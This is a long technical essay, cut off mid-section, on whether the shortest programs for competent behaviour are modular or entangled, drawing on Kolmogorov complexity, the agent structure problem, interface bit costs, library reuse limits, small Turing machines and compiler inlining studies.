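# Interface costs and reuse: whether the shortest programs are modular or entangled

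## What is a modular program, and why might the shortest program not be one?

A modular program consists of parts that each do one job, and a programmer can find, replace or move any part without rewriting the rest. Most large software is modular because people have to read and repair it. But every part needs a boundary, a name and an agreed format for the data that passes in and out, which all make the program longer. If only length matters and nobody has to read the program, one with entangled functions might be shorter.

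The question of whether the shortest program is modular arises wherever something selects for small size, as in compilers, genomes and neural networks. It matters especially in the theory of agents. Consider the shortest program that acts competently in many different situations. It might contain a planner (a procedure that finds actions by searching over their predicted outcomes) and a world model (a part that predicts how the environment will respond), or those words might only describe what the program does as a whole. People have argued for both views, but they often conflate two questions: whether the program describes a component once and uses it in many places, and whether that component is a separate part.

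### One program, written twice

A shop takes 10 per cent off a price and then adds 20 per cent tax. Here is a Python program for the till:

```
def add_tax(amount):
    return amount * 1.2
price = float(input())
print(add_tax(price * 0.9))
```

The helper `add_tax` is a module, a part of the program that does one job and that a programmer can identify, replace or move without changing the rest. Its opening line marks where it begins, names it and specifies that it accepts one number. The `return` line specifies that it hands back one number. The name, input and output make up its interface, the agreed way for other parts of the program to call a module and exchange data with it. The last line of the program uses the name `add_tax` in place of the tax calculation, and the computer follows the name to the calculation. Programmers call this indirection.

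The same till can run on less:

```
price = float(input())
print(price * 1.08)
```

Two steps turn the longer listing into the shorter one. The first, called inlining, replaces the call with the helper's body, so the last line becomes `print(price * 0.9 * 1.2)`. The second multiplies the two constants together. Both programs print the same amount for every price, apart from rounding in the last decimal places, but the shorter one is 42 characters long instead of 95.

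Now suppose the government raises the tax to 25 per cent. In the version with the helper, the programmer changes 1.2 to 1.25. In the merged version, the programmer has to change 1.08 to 1.125, but can't work out the new number from 1.08 alone, because 1.08 could also stand for a 35 per cent tax after a 20 per cent discount. The two functions are entangled, meaning they share code, bits or units in a way that prevents anyone from removing or changing one without affecting the other.

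Reuse is different from modularity. If the shop's program stores 1.08 as `rate` and applies it to tea, jam and delivery charges, it contains the number once and uses it three times, but this doesn't make the tax any more separate from the rest of the program.

### Three senses of "modular"

People use "modular" in at least three senses, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. In the first sense, the program's text shows where each part starts and stops. In the second, an observer can sort the program's pieces into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. This is the usual sense for brains and gene networks, which carry no markings. In the third, someone can change one function without changing the others. Four versions of the till program differ in which of these senses they meet.

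| How the program computes the price | Marked boundary? | Few connections between groups? | Can the tax change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add_tax(price * 0.9)`, with 1.2 inside the helper | yes | yes | yes |
| `price * 0.9 * 1.2` | no | yes | yes |
| `add_tax(price)`, with 1.08 inside the helper | yes | yes | no |
| `price * 1.08` | no | no, there is only one group | no |

The version that hides 1.08 inside a helper called `add_tax` looks modular because the helper has a boundary, a name and a narrow interface. But 1.08 combines the tax with the discount, so a programmer who replaced it with a new tax rate would unknowingly remove the discount. Conversely, a routine can have many connections and still be easy to replace. A realistic tax routine might read twenty facts about the customer and the goods, and a programmer could easily swap it for another that reads the same facts.

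Neural networks show the same mismatches. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training method that sends each input to a few groups of neurons and adds an incentive for different inputs to use different groups, because separation in the architecture does not guarantee that the groups take on meaningful roles. Roles can also change while the architecture stays the same. According to *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026), Béna and Goodman (2025) found that modules may lose their specialisation when information is available everywhere in the network and regain it when access is restricted.

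*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are both "fractured" and "entangled". Fractured means that the network holds redundant pieces of what could have been one reused function, and entangled means that behaviours that ought to be independent disturb each other. A program can easily have one fault without the other, as the program with the shared `rate` of 1.08 is entangled but not fractured.

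### Measuring the length of a program

Characters are a crude measure, since a terser programmer could shorten both listings. The exact notion is description length, the number of bits it takes to write an object down in a fixed language. Its lower limit is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it as a minimum over programs p together with any input y that the program reads:

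K(x) = min { l(p) + l(y) : p, given y, prints x and halts }

Here l is length in bits. A string of ten thousand 1s has a small K because a short loop prints it. The first n bits of π also have a small K, because the program needs only about log n bits to specify n. Most strings can't be compressed much: among strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2^k has a K more than k bits below n. The same measure applies to a policy, the function that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. A policy's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

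K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For example, a Java translator written in LISP, together with the shortest Java program for x, forms a LISP program that prints x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for any two general-purpose languages, where C does not depend on x.

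The constant hardly matters for very long strings, and Grünwald and Vitányi stress that the theory is about growth, so a statement such as "K(a) = b" means little on its own. But the constant matters a good deal for modularity, because defining a function may take little code in one language and a lot in another. A third language might include a ready-made planner as a single instruction, which would make programs that plan short simply because of how the language was designed. Any claim about whether the shortest program for some behaviour is modular therefore has to specify the language or rest on added length that keeps growing as the behaviour gets more complex.

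No program can compute K for every string. Compressors such as gzip give upper bounds, but in general nobody can tell whether a still shorter program exists. This rules out the direct experiment of printing out the shortest program for some complicated behaviour and looking for the planner.

### The agent structure problem

The question about planners comes from agent foundations, a small field whose researchers try to define agents mathematically. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group in the field, the idea became popular when John Wentworth described a version of it and offered a bounty for progress. Wentworth's 2022 version concerns a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of outcomes. He asked whether such a system must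 have a world model and a search process inside it, and a proof that it merely behaves as if it had them would not count.

Wentworth's companion essay, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines general-purpose search by its interface, as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gave the question a loose mathematical shape. On Altair's working definition, an agent has a world model, which starts out ignorant and updates as observations come in; a planning module, which puts forward candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their results; and a representation of values, which selects the preferred result. The setting is a loop. At each time step the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory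 and emits an action, and the action changes the state of the environment. Altair imagines running every policy π in some large class in every environment in another large class, scoring each policy's overall performance by time t, and keeping only

{ π : performance(π, t) ≥ r and length(π) ≤ L }

for some required score r and length limit L.

The environments have to differ in ways that a simple rule cannot handle. If all of them were mazes without loops, and the score depended only on reaching the exit, then "keep to the left wall" would succeed every time without anything resembling a plan. The length limit L must also be large enough to allow a competent policy, so Altair set it no lower than the length of some policy that is an agent. The hoped-for theorem would give a lower bound on how much agent structure a policy must have, given its length, running time and score. Altair declined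 to call this even a conjecture, because "amount of agent structure" had no definition yet, and acknowledged that some policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure at all.

It is disputed whether real training applies anything like the limit L. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov argues that large networks generalise because training with weight decay finds solutions whose weights have a low sum of squares, which is not the same as having a short description. Lucius Bushnaq replies that he sees hints in some of his own mathematics that the two may be nearly equivalent, though he was not sure that the mathematics yields Kolmogorov complexity rather than some other measure. Conclusions about the shortest programs apply to trained networks only to the extent that something like this equivalence holds.

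### What a length limit rules out

Altair needs the limit because of lookup tables. Any policy over a finite time can be written as a table that lists every possible sequence of observations and the action the policy would take after each. The table behaves exactly like the original policy but contains no planner, so performance alone cannot show how a program is structured.

Tables are enormous, however. Suppose the agent receives one of ten possible observations at each step. After 20 steps there are 10^20 possible histories. A table with one bit per row takes up 10^20 bits, or 12.5 million terabytes, and each further step multiplies that by ten. A program that computes the actions stays the same length whether it runs for 20 steps or 20,000.

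Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, puts numbers on the general case. Someone tests a black box on 100 inputs of a billion bits each and gets outputs of the same length. A table that spells everything out needs at least 200 billion bits. A cleverer table replaces its entries with short codewords and gives the commonest entries the shortest ones. If the table has N cells and the i-th distinct entry fills n_i of them, the cells together need at least

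Σ n_i log₂(N / n_i)

bits, which comes to N log₂ N when no entry repeats. For the 100 tests N is 200, and the bound falls from 200 billion bits to about 1,530. The drop is so steep because the formula leaves out the program that turns codewords back into billion-bit strings. The bound is safe, then, but loose. It still rises without end as the tests pile up: a box whose program is a million bits long cannot be a pure table once it has answered about 31,400 tests correctly, provided that all the inputs and outputs differ.

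Harwood calls this a "very weak" selection theorem. A selection theorem is a result that lets us infer what is inside a system from how well it performs. Readers of the post questioned the word "pure", since a program might compute a number's last digit and then look up that digit's square in a ten-row table. Harwood agrees that the bound doesn't apply to such hybrids, but says a program that finds the last digit has already captured something real about the function.

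The limit therefore rules out the giant table but allows every mixture of table and calculation. niplav (2026), in *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, suggests that large language models are such a mixture, with a vast stock of shallow circuits that combine to produce capable behaviour without apparent agent structure. The suggestion is based mostly on how models from early 2026 behaved, not on an inventory of their circuits, and several commenters replied that simple pieces can combine into something quite different in kind. Even so, it describes a possible policy that is neither a table nor a planner.

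### From "short" to "made of parts"

The crucial step in Altair's proposal is that if a well-performing table has a compressed version, that version may be among the short policies, and then "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy". This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what that structure is. Compressing the till program, for example, produced 1.08. The filter doesn't check whether a surviving policy keeps its world model, planner and values in different places, or has them as parts at all. The proposal needs a further argument that short policies are made of a world model, a planner and a representation of values.

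Several recent theorems derive facts about a program's internals from its good performance, but they don't show that the program is modular. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m actions about which an observer initially knows nothing. It proves that learning which policy is optimal for a given reward gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. A plain list of one action per state also takes 2,000 bits to write down, and it satisfies the theorem without containing a model or a planner. The paper explicitly makes no claim about the form a world model must take.

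*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a policy succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, one can recover an approximate model of the environment from the policy's choices. The method uses only those choices, so it would work equally well on a lookup table that made the same ones.

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer, because its theorems concern the agent's memory. An agent has low average regret if it falls only slightly short of the best achievable success rate. Such an agent cannot store two histories as the same memory state if they call for opposite and confident bets. When the tests fall into separate blocks, this requirement holds within every block, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity". The result requires the memory to preserve certain distinctions, but not to store them separately.

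A two-bit memory is enough to show the difference. Suppose bit a records whether a door is open and bit b records whether it is raining. An agent could instead store b and a third bit c, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they agree. It can still recover both facts, so it can act just as well as before. But flipping the stored b to change only the weather record also changes the door record. Nayebi's convergence theorem allows this, since it shows that two good and minimal agents have the same memory only up to a reversible recoding, and the swap from (a, b) to (b, c) is such a recoding. His discussion section predicts "modular specialization" in capable systems generally, but the theorems do not establish this if the phrase means separate parts.

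### The two arguments

One way to fill the gap is to argue that the shortest program for a complex behaviour has no separate parts. A modular program's boundaries, names, calls and data formats take up bits, and a program without them could choose the same actions. If two modules can be merged, with no interface between them and any common code shared, and the program gets shorter while its behaviour stays the same, then the modular version was not the shortest. A more complex behaviour involves more functions, so there are more interfaces to remove and more chances for two functions to be combined into one piece of code, as the discount and the tax were combined into a single number. If this argument holds all the way, the shortest program interleaves its functions so thoroughly that no part of it is "the planner" or "the world model". An observer could still truthfully say that the program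 plans, but could not point to the bits that do the planning.

The opposing argument is that a policy that must achieve many goals can be shorter if it reuses the same parts for all of them. A policy with a separate routine for each goal grows by a whole routine whenever a goal is added. It could instead hold one model of how the environment responds and one procedure that searches over the model's predictions, so that each new goal adds only the bits needed to state it. Wentworth reasons along these lines when he expects search to appear in trained systems, because selection favours compact policies and a search process that accepts many goals is a compact way to get many competent behaviours. The interface adds to the program's length once, while the saving recurs with every goal. On this view, the shortest program for a wide range of competent behaviour does contain a planner and a world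 model.

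## What does an interface cost, and when does reuse repay it?

A module's definition adds length to a program, and so does each call to it. Inlining the helper `add_tax` in the till program, while keeping the two constants separate, shortens the program from 95 characters to 47. Merging the constants saves only five more. Even in a compact binary language, defining and calling a module takes some bits.

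### Boundaries, names, arguments and formats

A machine that reads a program as an unbroken string of bits must determine where each module's body ends. Dodis, Pǎtraşcu and Thorup (2010) explain in *Changing Base without Losing Space* that the textbook solution is an Elias code, which puts the length in front of the data. One version gives the number of binary digits in the length and then the length itself. This adds 16 bits to a body of 1,000 bits and 9 bits to a body of 20. The best possible total for n bits of data is about n + log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + ⋯, so the marker takes up a smaller share of the total as modules get longer. Inlined code needs no marker because it runs straight on into the next instruction.

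A call must then identify one module. With n equally used modules this takes log₂ n bits, which is 8 bits for 256 modules and 10 for 1,024. If the program calls some modules more often than others, the popular ones can have shorter names, and the ideal length for a module that receives a share p of the calls is −log₂ p bits. A module with half the calls needs one bit. Short names for some modules force longer names on the rest, because a reader can tell where each name ends only if the sum of 2^(−length) over all the names is at most 1. A one-bit name takes up half of that sum. Veldhuizen (2005), in *Software Libraries and Their Reuse*, deduces that in a library with no size limit, the nth most used component needs a name of at least roughly log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + ⋯ bits, which is about 16 bits for the thousandth component.

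A call's arguments can take more bits than the function's name. If a program has 16 variables and a call passes three of them, identifying them takes 12 bits.

Finally, the caller and module must use the same data layout. A module that returns one of three answers will typically use a two-bit field, in which one of the four patterns never occurs. This wasted space recurs in every such field, and a program can recover it only by giving up the fields. If the caller holds the data in another form, it also needs extra code to convert it.

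### Five symbols in eight bits

Suppose a module hands over five symbols, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. In separate two-bit fields they take 10 bits. But five such symbols have only 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and 8 bits can distinguish 256, so one 8-bit number can hold all five:

N = t₁ + 3t₂ + 9t₃ + 27t₄ + 81t₅

The symbols 2, 0, 1, 2, 1 become 2 + 0 + 9 + 54 + 81 = 146, which is 10010010 in binary. Each bit depends on more than one symbol. The last bit, for example, shows whether N is odd. Since 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 are all odd, N is odd exactly when the sum of the five symbols is odd. Changing the fifth symbol from 1 to 0 turns 146 into 65, or 01000001, and flips five of the eight bits.

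The same contrast separates two standard methods of compression. Huffman coding gives every symbol its own codeword with a whole number of bits. For three equally likely symbols, the codewords could be 0, 10 and 11, which average 1⅔ bits, so five symbols take 8⅓ bits on average. Whole-bit codewords waste much more space when one symbol is very common. If a message uses two symbols and one appears 99% of the time, each symbol carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. A Huffman code still uses one bit per symbol, so 1,000 symbols take 1,000 bits instead of about 81.

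Arithmetic coding gets close to 81 because it encodes the entire message as one number. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that corresponds to the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. At the end it outputs the shortest binary number inside the final interval. The expected length is within a constant of the theoretical minimum, but the symbols no longer have separate places in the output. Dodis and colleagues explain that in the usual implementation, the next bit is undetermined while the interval straddles the midpoint, so the encoder counts the pending bits and writes them together once a later symbol determines them. In the worst case, reading a symbol from the middle of the message requires decoding a stretch that grows in proportion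 to the message.

Dodis and colleagues prove that tight packing and separate access are compatible when symbols are equally likely. A list of n symbols from an alphabet of Σ symbols fits into n log₂ Σ bits, rounded up to a whole number, and no encoding can guarantee less. A computer can still read or rewrite any single symbol in constant time, however long the list is. Storing each decimal digit in its own four-bit field would waste about 0.68 bits per digit.

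The method fills the spare room beside one value with a piece of the next. Suppose the encoder has to store a three-valued symbol y = 2, and the next value is the packed number x = 146 from above, which has 243 possible values. Storing y alone in two bits would waste one of the four patterns. So the encoder divides x by 21, which gives 146 = 6 × 21 + 20, and combines the remainder with y as 20 × 3 + 2 = 62. The 21 × 3 = 63 possible results fill all but one of the 64 patterns of six bits. The quotient 6, which Dodis and colleagues call the spill, has 12 possible values and is stored with a piece of the value after x. To read y, the computer divides 62 by 3 and takes the remainder, 2. To read x, it also needs the spill, which it recovers from the next group of bits. With larger numbers, the waste per step shrinks so quickly that all the steps together lose less than one bit.

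Each value therefore occupies at most two groups of bits and shares both with other values. Such a list is not modular in the first sense given in the previous section, because no boundary separates one symbol from the next. It is modular in the third sense, because when the method rewrites one symbol, it recomputes the bits shared with a neighbour so that the neighbour keeps its value.

The theorem covers only equally likely symbols, and Dodis and colleagues note that extending it to uneven probabilities would solve what they considered perhaps the most important open problem in their field. Constant time also assumes a computer that reads whole words of memory. If a reader may inspect only t bits, a result by Emanuele Viola, which they cite, shows that the encoding must waste at least n/2^(O(t)) bits. This minimum shrinks exponentially as t grows but never reaches zero. The decoding procedure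 also adds length, and for a list of five symbols it would add more than packing saves. Even so, packing supports a weaker claim than the argument for entangled programs needs. Fixed fields waste bits, and the shortest encoding may well have none, but its items can still be read and replaced separately.

### The break-even rule

Whether a module shortens a program depends on how many places use it. Suppose the same kind of job comes up in k places. Without a module, each place has its own copy of the code, tailored to that place, and the copies have an average length of s bits. Together they take ks bits. With a module, the program contains one general body of b bits, a one-off overhead of h bits for the definition, and k calls of c bits each, for a total of b + h + kc. The version with the module is shorter when ks > b + h + kc, or

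k(s − c) > b + h

The overheads listed above give plausible values. Suppose a library has 256 equally used modules and each call passes one of eight variables. A call then needs 8 bits for the name, 3 for the argument and 1 to mark it as a call, so c = 12. A 20-bit body needs 9 bits for its end marker and 1 to mark it as a definition, so h = 10. If every tailored copy is as long as the body, then b = s = 20 and the condition becomes 8k > 30. For three uses, the copies take 60 bits and the module with its calls takes 66. For four, the copies take 80 and the module with its calls takes 78, so the module makes the program shorter from the fourth use on.

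Here k is the number of places in the program's text that use the module. A loop body that runs a million times appears in the text once, so it counts as one use. A module with only one use always makes the program longer, because inlining it would remove both the call and the definition's overhead.

A module also never shortens the program if s is at most c, however often it is used, because every call is then at least as long as the code it replaces. This is the case for very small jobs. For larger jobs, the length of the interface soon stops mattering. When the copies are identical, so that s = b, two uses are enough to shorten the program if b exceeds 2c + h, which is 34 bits with these values of c and h. Any longer stretch of code that occurs twice in exactly the same form therefore belongs in a module, or at least in some shared piece of code.

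Tailoring changes the result much more. A general routine has to handle every case that any caller might need, whereas a copy can leave out whatever its own place never uses. Suppose this cuts the average copy from 20 bits to 14. The saving per use drops from 8 bits to 2, and the module shortens the program only from the sixteenth use. If the average copy is cut to 12 bits, the module never saves anything. Larger libraries also need longer module names. If the library grows from 256 to 1,024 modules, every call gets two bits longer, and the original 20-bit module saves bits overall from the sixth use instead of the fourth. The case for separate copies, and for merging each copy with its surroundings, is therefore strongest for small jobs whose details vary from place to place, while the case for reuse is stronger for long, exact repeats.

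Library learning automates this calculation. A program searches a collection of finished programs for fragments worth defining as modules, and scores them by the total length of the library and the programs rewritten to use it. With the same c and h, a 20-bit fragment that occurs ten times saves 10 × 8 − 30 = 50 bits, and a 45-bit fragment that occurs three times saves 3 × 33 − 55 = 44. If each occurrence of the long fragment contains the short one, though, making the short one a module shrinks the long one to 37 bits. Making the long one a module as well then saves only 3 × 25 − 47 = 28. Because the value of a module depends on which other modules exist, a library learner has to search among combinations rather than score each fragment once.

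### Veldhuizen's limit on reuse

The break-even rule assumes the amount of repetition is known. Veldhuizen asks how much repetition a field of programming offers. The analysis considers all the programs that people in the field set out to write, each written without a library, and assigns each one the probability that someone wants it. The parameter H is the entropy of that distribution per bit of program length. It is 1 if all programs are equally likely, and it approaches 0 as the programs in the field become more alike.

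The limit follows from Shannon's coding theorem. On average, no encoding can bring programs of s bits below Hs bits, and writing a program with a library is one way of encoding it. A library can therefore remove at most (1 − H)s bits on average. Veldhuizen equates the removed code with the reused code and concludes that at most a share 1 − H of a program can come from libraries. In a field with H = 0.3, programs of 100,000 bits shrink to 30,000 at best. If H is higher than 0.3, an organisation cannot reach 70 per cent reuse, whatever tools or incentives it provides.

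When H is 1, only a fixed number of components are useful in a program, so the reused share tends to zero as programs grow. When H lies between 0 and 1, no finite library reaches the limit, and there is always another component worth adding. The proof assumes that each stand-alone program is about as short as any program with the same behaviour. If a finite library shortened them by a fixed proportion, one could build the library into an interpreter for the language. The interpreter would add only a constant to a program's length, the same constant by which K varies between languages, so sufficiently long programs would have shorter stand-alone equivalents, which contradicts the assumption.

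This theory doesn't count the library's own length. To show that some library can reach the limit, Veldhuizen includes every possible program as a component, gives the likeliest programs the shortest names, and calls the construction "wildly impractical". Anyone looking for one shortest program has to count the library as part of it, so b and h matter again. The individual programs in the proof are incompressible, and they get shorter only because their common content has moved into the library. The limit therefore applies to a collection of programs, or to a single program that contains many similar routines.

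Veldhuizen also derives how large the components can be. Let λ(n) be the number of times that the nth most used component appears per bit of a program written with the library, and let S(n) be the number of bits that each use saves. The savings have to add up to the total:

Σ λ(n) S(n) = (1 − H)/H

The names of the components have to fit inside the program, so λ(n) must fall slightly faster than 1/n. If it falls at about that rate, S(n) cannot grow like any power of n, or the sum would be infinite. Veldhuizen takes the result to mean that the saving per use grows roughly in line with the length of the component's name, multiplied by (1 − H)/H. The multiplier is 1 when H is 0.5, 9 when H is 0.1, and 0.11 when H is 0.9. For programmers to wire together components a thousand times larger than the wiring, H has to be about 0.001, which is possible only in a field whose programs are almost all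 alike.

To compare the theory with real software, Veldhuizen counted references to shared subroutines on three Unix systems. The Linux machine had 455,716 components, the SunOS machine 110,306 and the Mac OS X machine 37,677. On all three, the number of references to the nth most used component fell off roughly as 1/n. For SunOS and Mac OS X, the match at the top of the list depends on starting the numbering at 50, which Veldhuizen did because the counts exclude machine instructions, the most common components. Curves of this shape appear in many fields, and the counts don't measure H or the number of bits saved, so they don't test the 1 − H limit. They do show that many subroutines have only a few references each. By the break-even rule, the small ones among these probably make the system longer, and programmers keep them for other reasons.

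### An interpreter that repaid 3,860 states

An interpreter, a program that runs programs written in another language, is a very long module that only has to be included once. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) counted exactly how much length an interpreter adds and how much it saves. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of symbols and a finite list of states. For each state and each symbol it might read, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state comes next. The number of states is a measure of the program's length.

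Yedidia and Aaronson wanted a small machine whose behaviour the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot settle. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it also cannot prove that a machine runs forever if that would imply ZFC is consistent. Their machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by Harvey Friedman. The statement, if true, would imply that ZFC is consistent. The machine's link to set theory depends on a result of Friedman's for which, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, no one has published a proof.

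They wrote the search in Laconic, a programming language of their own that resembles Java or Python, and then had to turn it into states. The obvious method, translating every instruction into its own group of states, makes the machine repeat much the same structure thousands of times. They instead used one set of states to lay out the variables on the tape, a second to write the program onto the tape in a compact code, and a third to read that code and carry it out. The third set, the interpreter, has 3,860 states and stays the same whatever program it runs.

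| What the machine searches for | States, translated directly | States, with the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture | 7,902 | 4,888 |
| A counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis | 36,146 | 5,372 |
| A counterexample to Friedman's statement | 340,943 | 7,910 |

The saving grows with program size, as the break-even rule predicts for a fixed overhead and a steady gain per instruction. The interpreter makes up 79 per cent of the Goldbach machine but only 49 per cent of the largest one.

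Part of the drop to 7,910 states comes from a second device, which also needs a fixed number of extra states. The code for Friedman's statement is 38,864 bits long, and with one state to write each bit, the whole machine would have 43,113 states. Yedidia and Aaronson instead stored the bits in the connections between states. Each of 3,534 states has a spare rule that can point to any of 2,048 others, and the choice of target encodes 11 bits. Another 127 states decode the bits. For a ten-bit string, the same device would add dozens of states to save five.

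However, direct translation is a weak baseline, as the Goldbach machine shows. After a draft of the paper circulated, two readers of Aaronson's blog built Goldbach machines by hand with 47 and 31 states, although no one had tested them in detail when the paper appeared. Even if both needed some repair, the interpreter alone is roughly a hundred times larger than either. A short program doesn't contain enough repetition for an interpreter to reduce the total size.

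The record for set theory has fallen a long way since. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 432-state machine by Andrew Wade from August 2025, followed by four new records within eleven days in October 2026. The last of these, by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October, has 215 states and comes with a proof that the proof assistant Rocq has checked. Shorter code was not the only source of these savings. Wade's machine leaves out one of the axioms, because the rest are consistent exactly when the full set is. The 230-state machine that held the record just before Reshetnikov's goes further, and works with a theory that appears to have a single axiom scheme, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on the social network Mastodon. (The 192-state machine that theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in November concerns New Foundations, a different set theory.)

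The first large cut, from 7,910 states to 1,919, came in the same month as the original paper. The new machine performs a different task, listing proofs from the axioms directly instead of using Friedman's statement. But the programmer Stefan O'Rear had also written a new compiler. He reports, as sorear in *metamath-turing-machines*, that it produces machines a few times smaller than Laconic's for programs of this kind. The compiler keeps no explicit record of which procedure called which. It makes a separate copy of a procedure for each combination of variables that the program passes to it, so calls don't have to carry arguments. It then represents the program as a branching diagram and merges identical branches wherever they occur. Much of the code still serves several purposes, but the shared pieces are the branches that happen to be identical, which need not match the procedures the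 programmer wrote.

O'Rear estimated that inlining the procedures the program uses only once would save about 2 per cent, and that joining most of the axioms into one statement, so that the machine needs no separate steps to choose among them, would save about 50 per cent. O'Rear had not tried the compiler on much larger programs, and thought Laconic might regain the lead there.

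## What do compilers do when told to make code as small as possible?

O'Rear's compiler served one unusual program, but ordinary compilers face similar choices, and most have a setting that favours small code over fast code. Compilers inline functions, merging them into their callers, mainly for speed. This often makes the program larger, because each call is replaced by a copy of the function, so inlining gives little support to the entangled view.

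The settings of LLVM, the open-source toolkit behind the Clang compiler, reflect this. LLVM estimates the cost of inlining each call and inlines it only if the estimate is below a threshold. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) gives the starting thresholds as 250 for the fastest code, 225 for the usual setting, 50 for small code and 5 for the smallest, so LLVM inlines less as the programmer asks for smaller code. The exception is when a function can't be used by any other file and has only one call left. The estimate for that call starts at −15,000, so LLVM almost always inlines it.

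### When inlining makes a program smaller

Inlining removes the call and lets the compiler delete the original function if nothing else needs it. The compiler can also simplify the inlined copy for its one use. Suppose the shop's till had a pricing routine with a flag for tax-free exports, and one call always set the flag to "no". The compiler could remove both the flag and the export code from the copy at that call.

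Lee, Hoag and Lanza (2022), in *Inlining for Size*, express the first two effects as a formula, which is the break-even rule in reverse. A function of size F with N calls of size C takes up F + NC before inlining and NF afterwards. Inlining therefore always saves space when there is one call, but with two or more it saves space only if the function is less than twice as long as a call. When the compiler had access to the whole program, most of the saving came from functions called from only one place in the code. Allowing up to three places added only 0.4 per cent.

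Developers usually compile large phone apps in pieces, so the compiler often can't determine whether a function has only one caller. Lee and colleagues added a step that counts calls across the pieces. It made a large social app 2.8 per cent smaller and a medium-sized chat app 4.0 per cent smaller.

The formula leaves out simplification, which is hard to predict without trying it. Vincent Lee, in *Reducing Code Size with Speculative Inlining*, a 2025 talk about LLVM, described a tool that inlines a call provisionally, runs the compiler's simplifications on the result and checks whether the change was worthwhile. Lee's rule of thumb is that inlining a function with one call site always saves space, provided the compiler can then delete the original. With two call sites, inlining usually saves space if the function is small, and Lee chose a limit of about 15 instructions by experiment. With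 three or more, it mostly makes the program larger. The method saves up to about 4 per cent, but it is so slow that the tool records its decisions and replays them in later builds.

Other measurements are similar. *Inlining for Code Size Reduction* (Pacheco, Goes and colleagues, 2021) combined the single-caller rule with an analysis that looks for calls where simplification will remove code. Compared with Clang's ordinary setting for small code, this saved 2.96 per cent on average and 11 per cent at best on MiBench, a collection of test programs.

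In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the inlining rule itself. They started from a rule that never inlines, and an evolutionary search kept the versions that made one of Google's search applications smallest. After a day and a half, the application was 5.23 per cent smaller than with LLVM's hand-written rule. Across more than ten production programs, the average reduction was 8.79 per cent. The evolved rule aggressively inlines functions with a single caller. It is also more likely to inline functions that only read data, because this often lets the compiler delete more unused code.

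Most of these savings come from functions with one caller, where no reuse offsets the code that the interface adds. They are little evidence about a component, such as a planner, that many parts of a program would call.

### Trying every inlining choice

All these rules are guesses about which calls to inline. In *Understanding and Exploiting Optimal Function Inlining* (2022), Theodoridis, Grosser and Su instead searched exhaustively for the best choices. They represented each source file as a call graph, a diagram with a point for every function and a line for every call, and labelled each line "inline" or "keep". A file with n calls has 2^n possible labellings, and the compiler can build the file under each one to find which gives the smallest code.

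A file with hundreds of calls has too many combinations to try directly, so Theodoridis and colleagues split the problem up. If two groups of functions never call each other, the choices in one group don't affect the size of the other. Two groups with ten calls each then need 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048 trials instead of 1,024 × 1,024, which is about a million. Most call graphs are connected, but some calls act as bridges between two halves. Once the search labels a bridge "keep", it can treat the halves separately. It must also examine the case where the bridge is inlined. Repeating this process cut the search space from as many as 2^349 combinations to 2^25, or about 34 million. They could then evaluate every inlining choice for 1,135 files from SPEC2017, a standard set of test programs.

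Even when set to produce small code, LLVM's own rule inlined too much in 23.7 per cent of cases. The best choices contained only short chains of inlined calls, so removing one interface did not regularly make it worthwhile to remove the next. A chain forms when one function absorbs a second that has already absorbed a third.

The short chains suggested a much faster method, which tests each call separately, with all the others left in place, and inlines those that make the program smaller on their own. On SPEC2017 it produced code 7 per cent smaller than LLVM's on average and up to 28 per cent smaller. When used to compile LLVM itself, it produced code 15 per cent smaller. The method can miss two calls that save space only when the compiler inlines both, so the gap between LLVM and the true optimum is at least as large as these figures.

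The gain also depended on the compiler's output language. SQLite, a database program, shrank by about 10 per cent when compiled to machine code for ordinary PC processors, but by only about 1 per cent when compiled to WebAssembly, a compact format for web browsers. How much inlining shrinks a program can therefore depend heavily on the output language, much as K can vary between languages for short programs.

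These searches were exhaustive only over inlining. A compiler works from a fixed list of simplifications and must preserve the program's behaviour exactly. It cannot replace two algorithms with a new one that does both jobs. Any of these files might have a shorter, more entangled version that inlining and the usual simplifications would not produce.

### Two functions in one body

Function merging comes closer to what the entanglement argument describes. *Function Merging by Sequence Alignment* (Rocha, Petoumenos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two functions from the test program sphinx. Both add a number to the front of a list by creating a new node, storing the number in it, linking it to the old list and returning it. The only difference is that one stores a 32-bit number and the other a 64-bit number.

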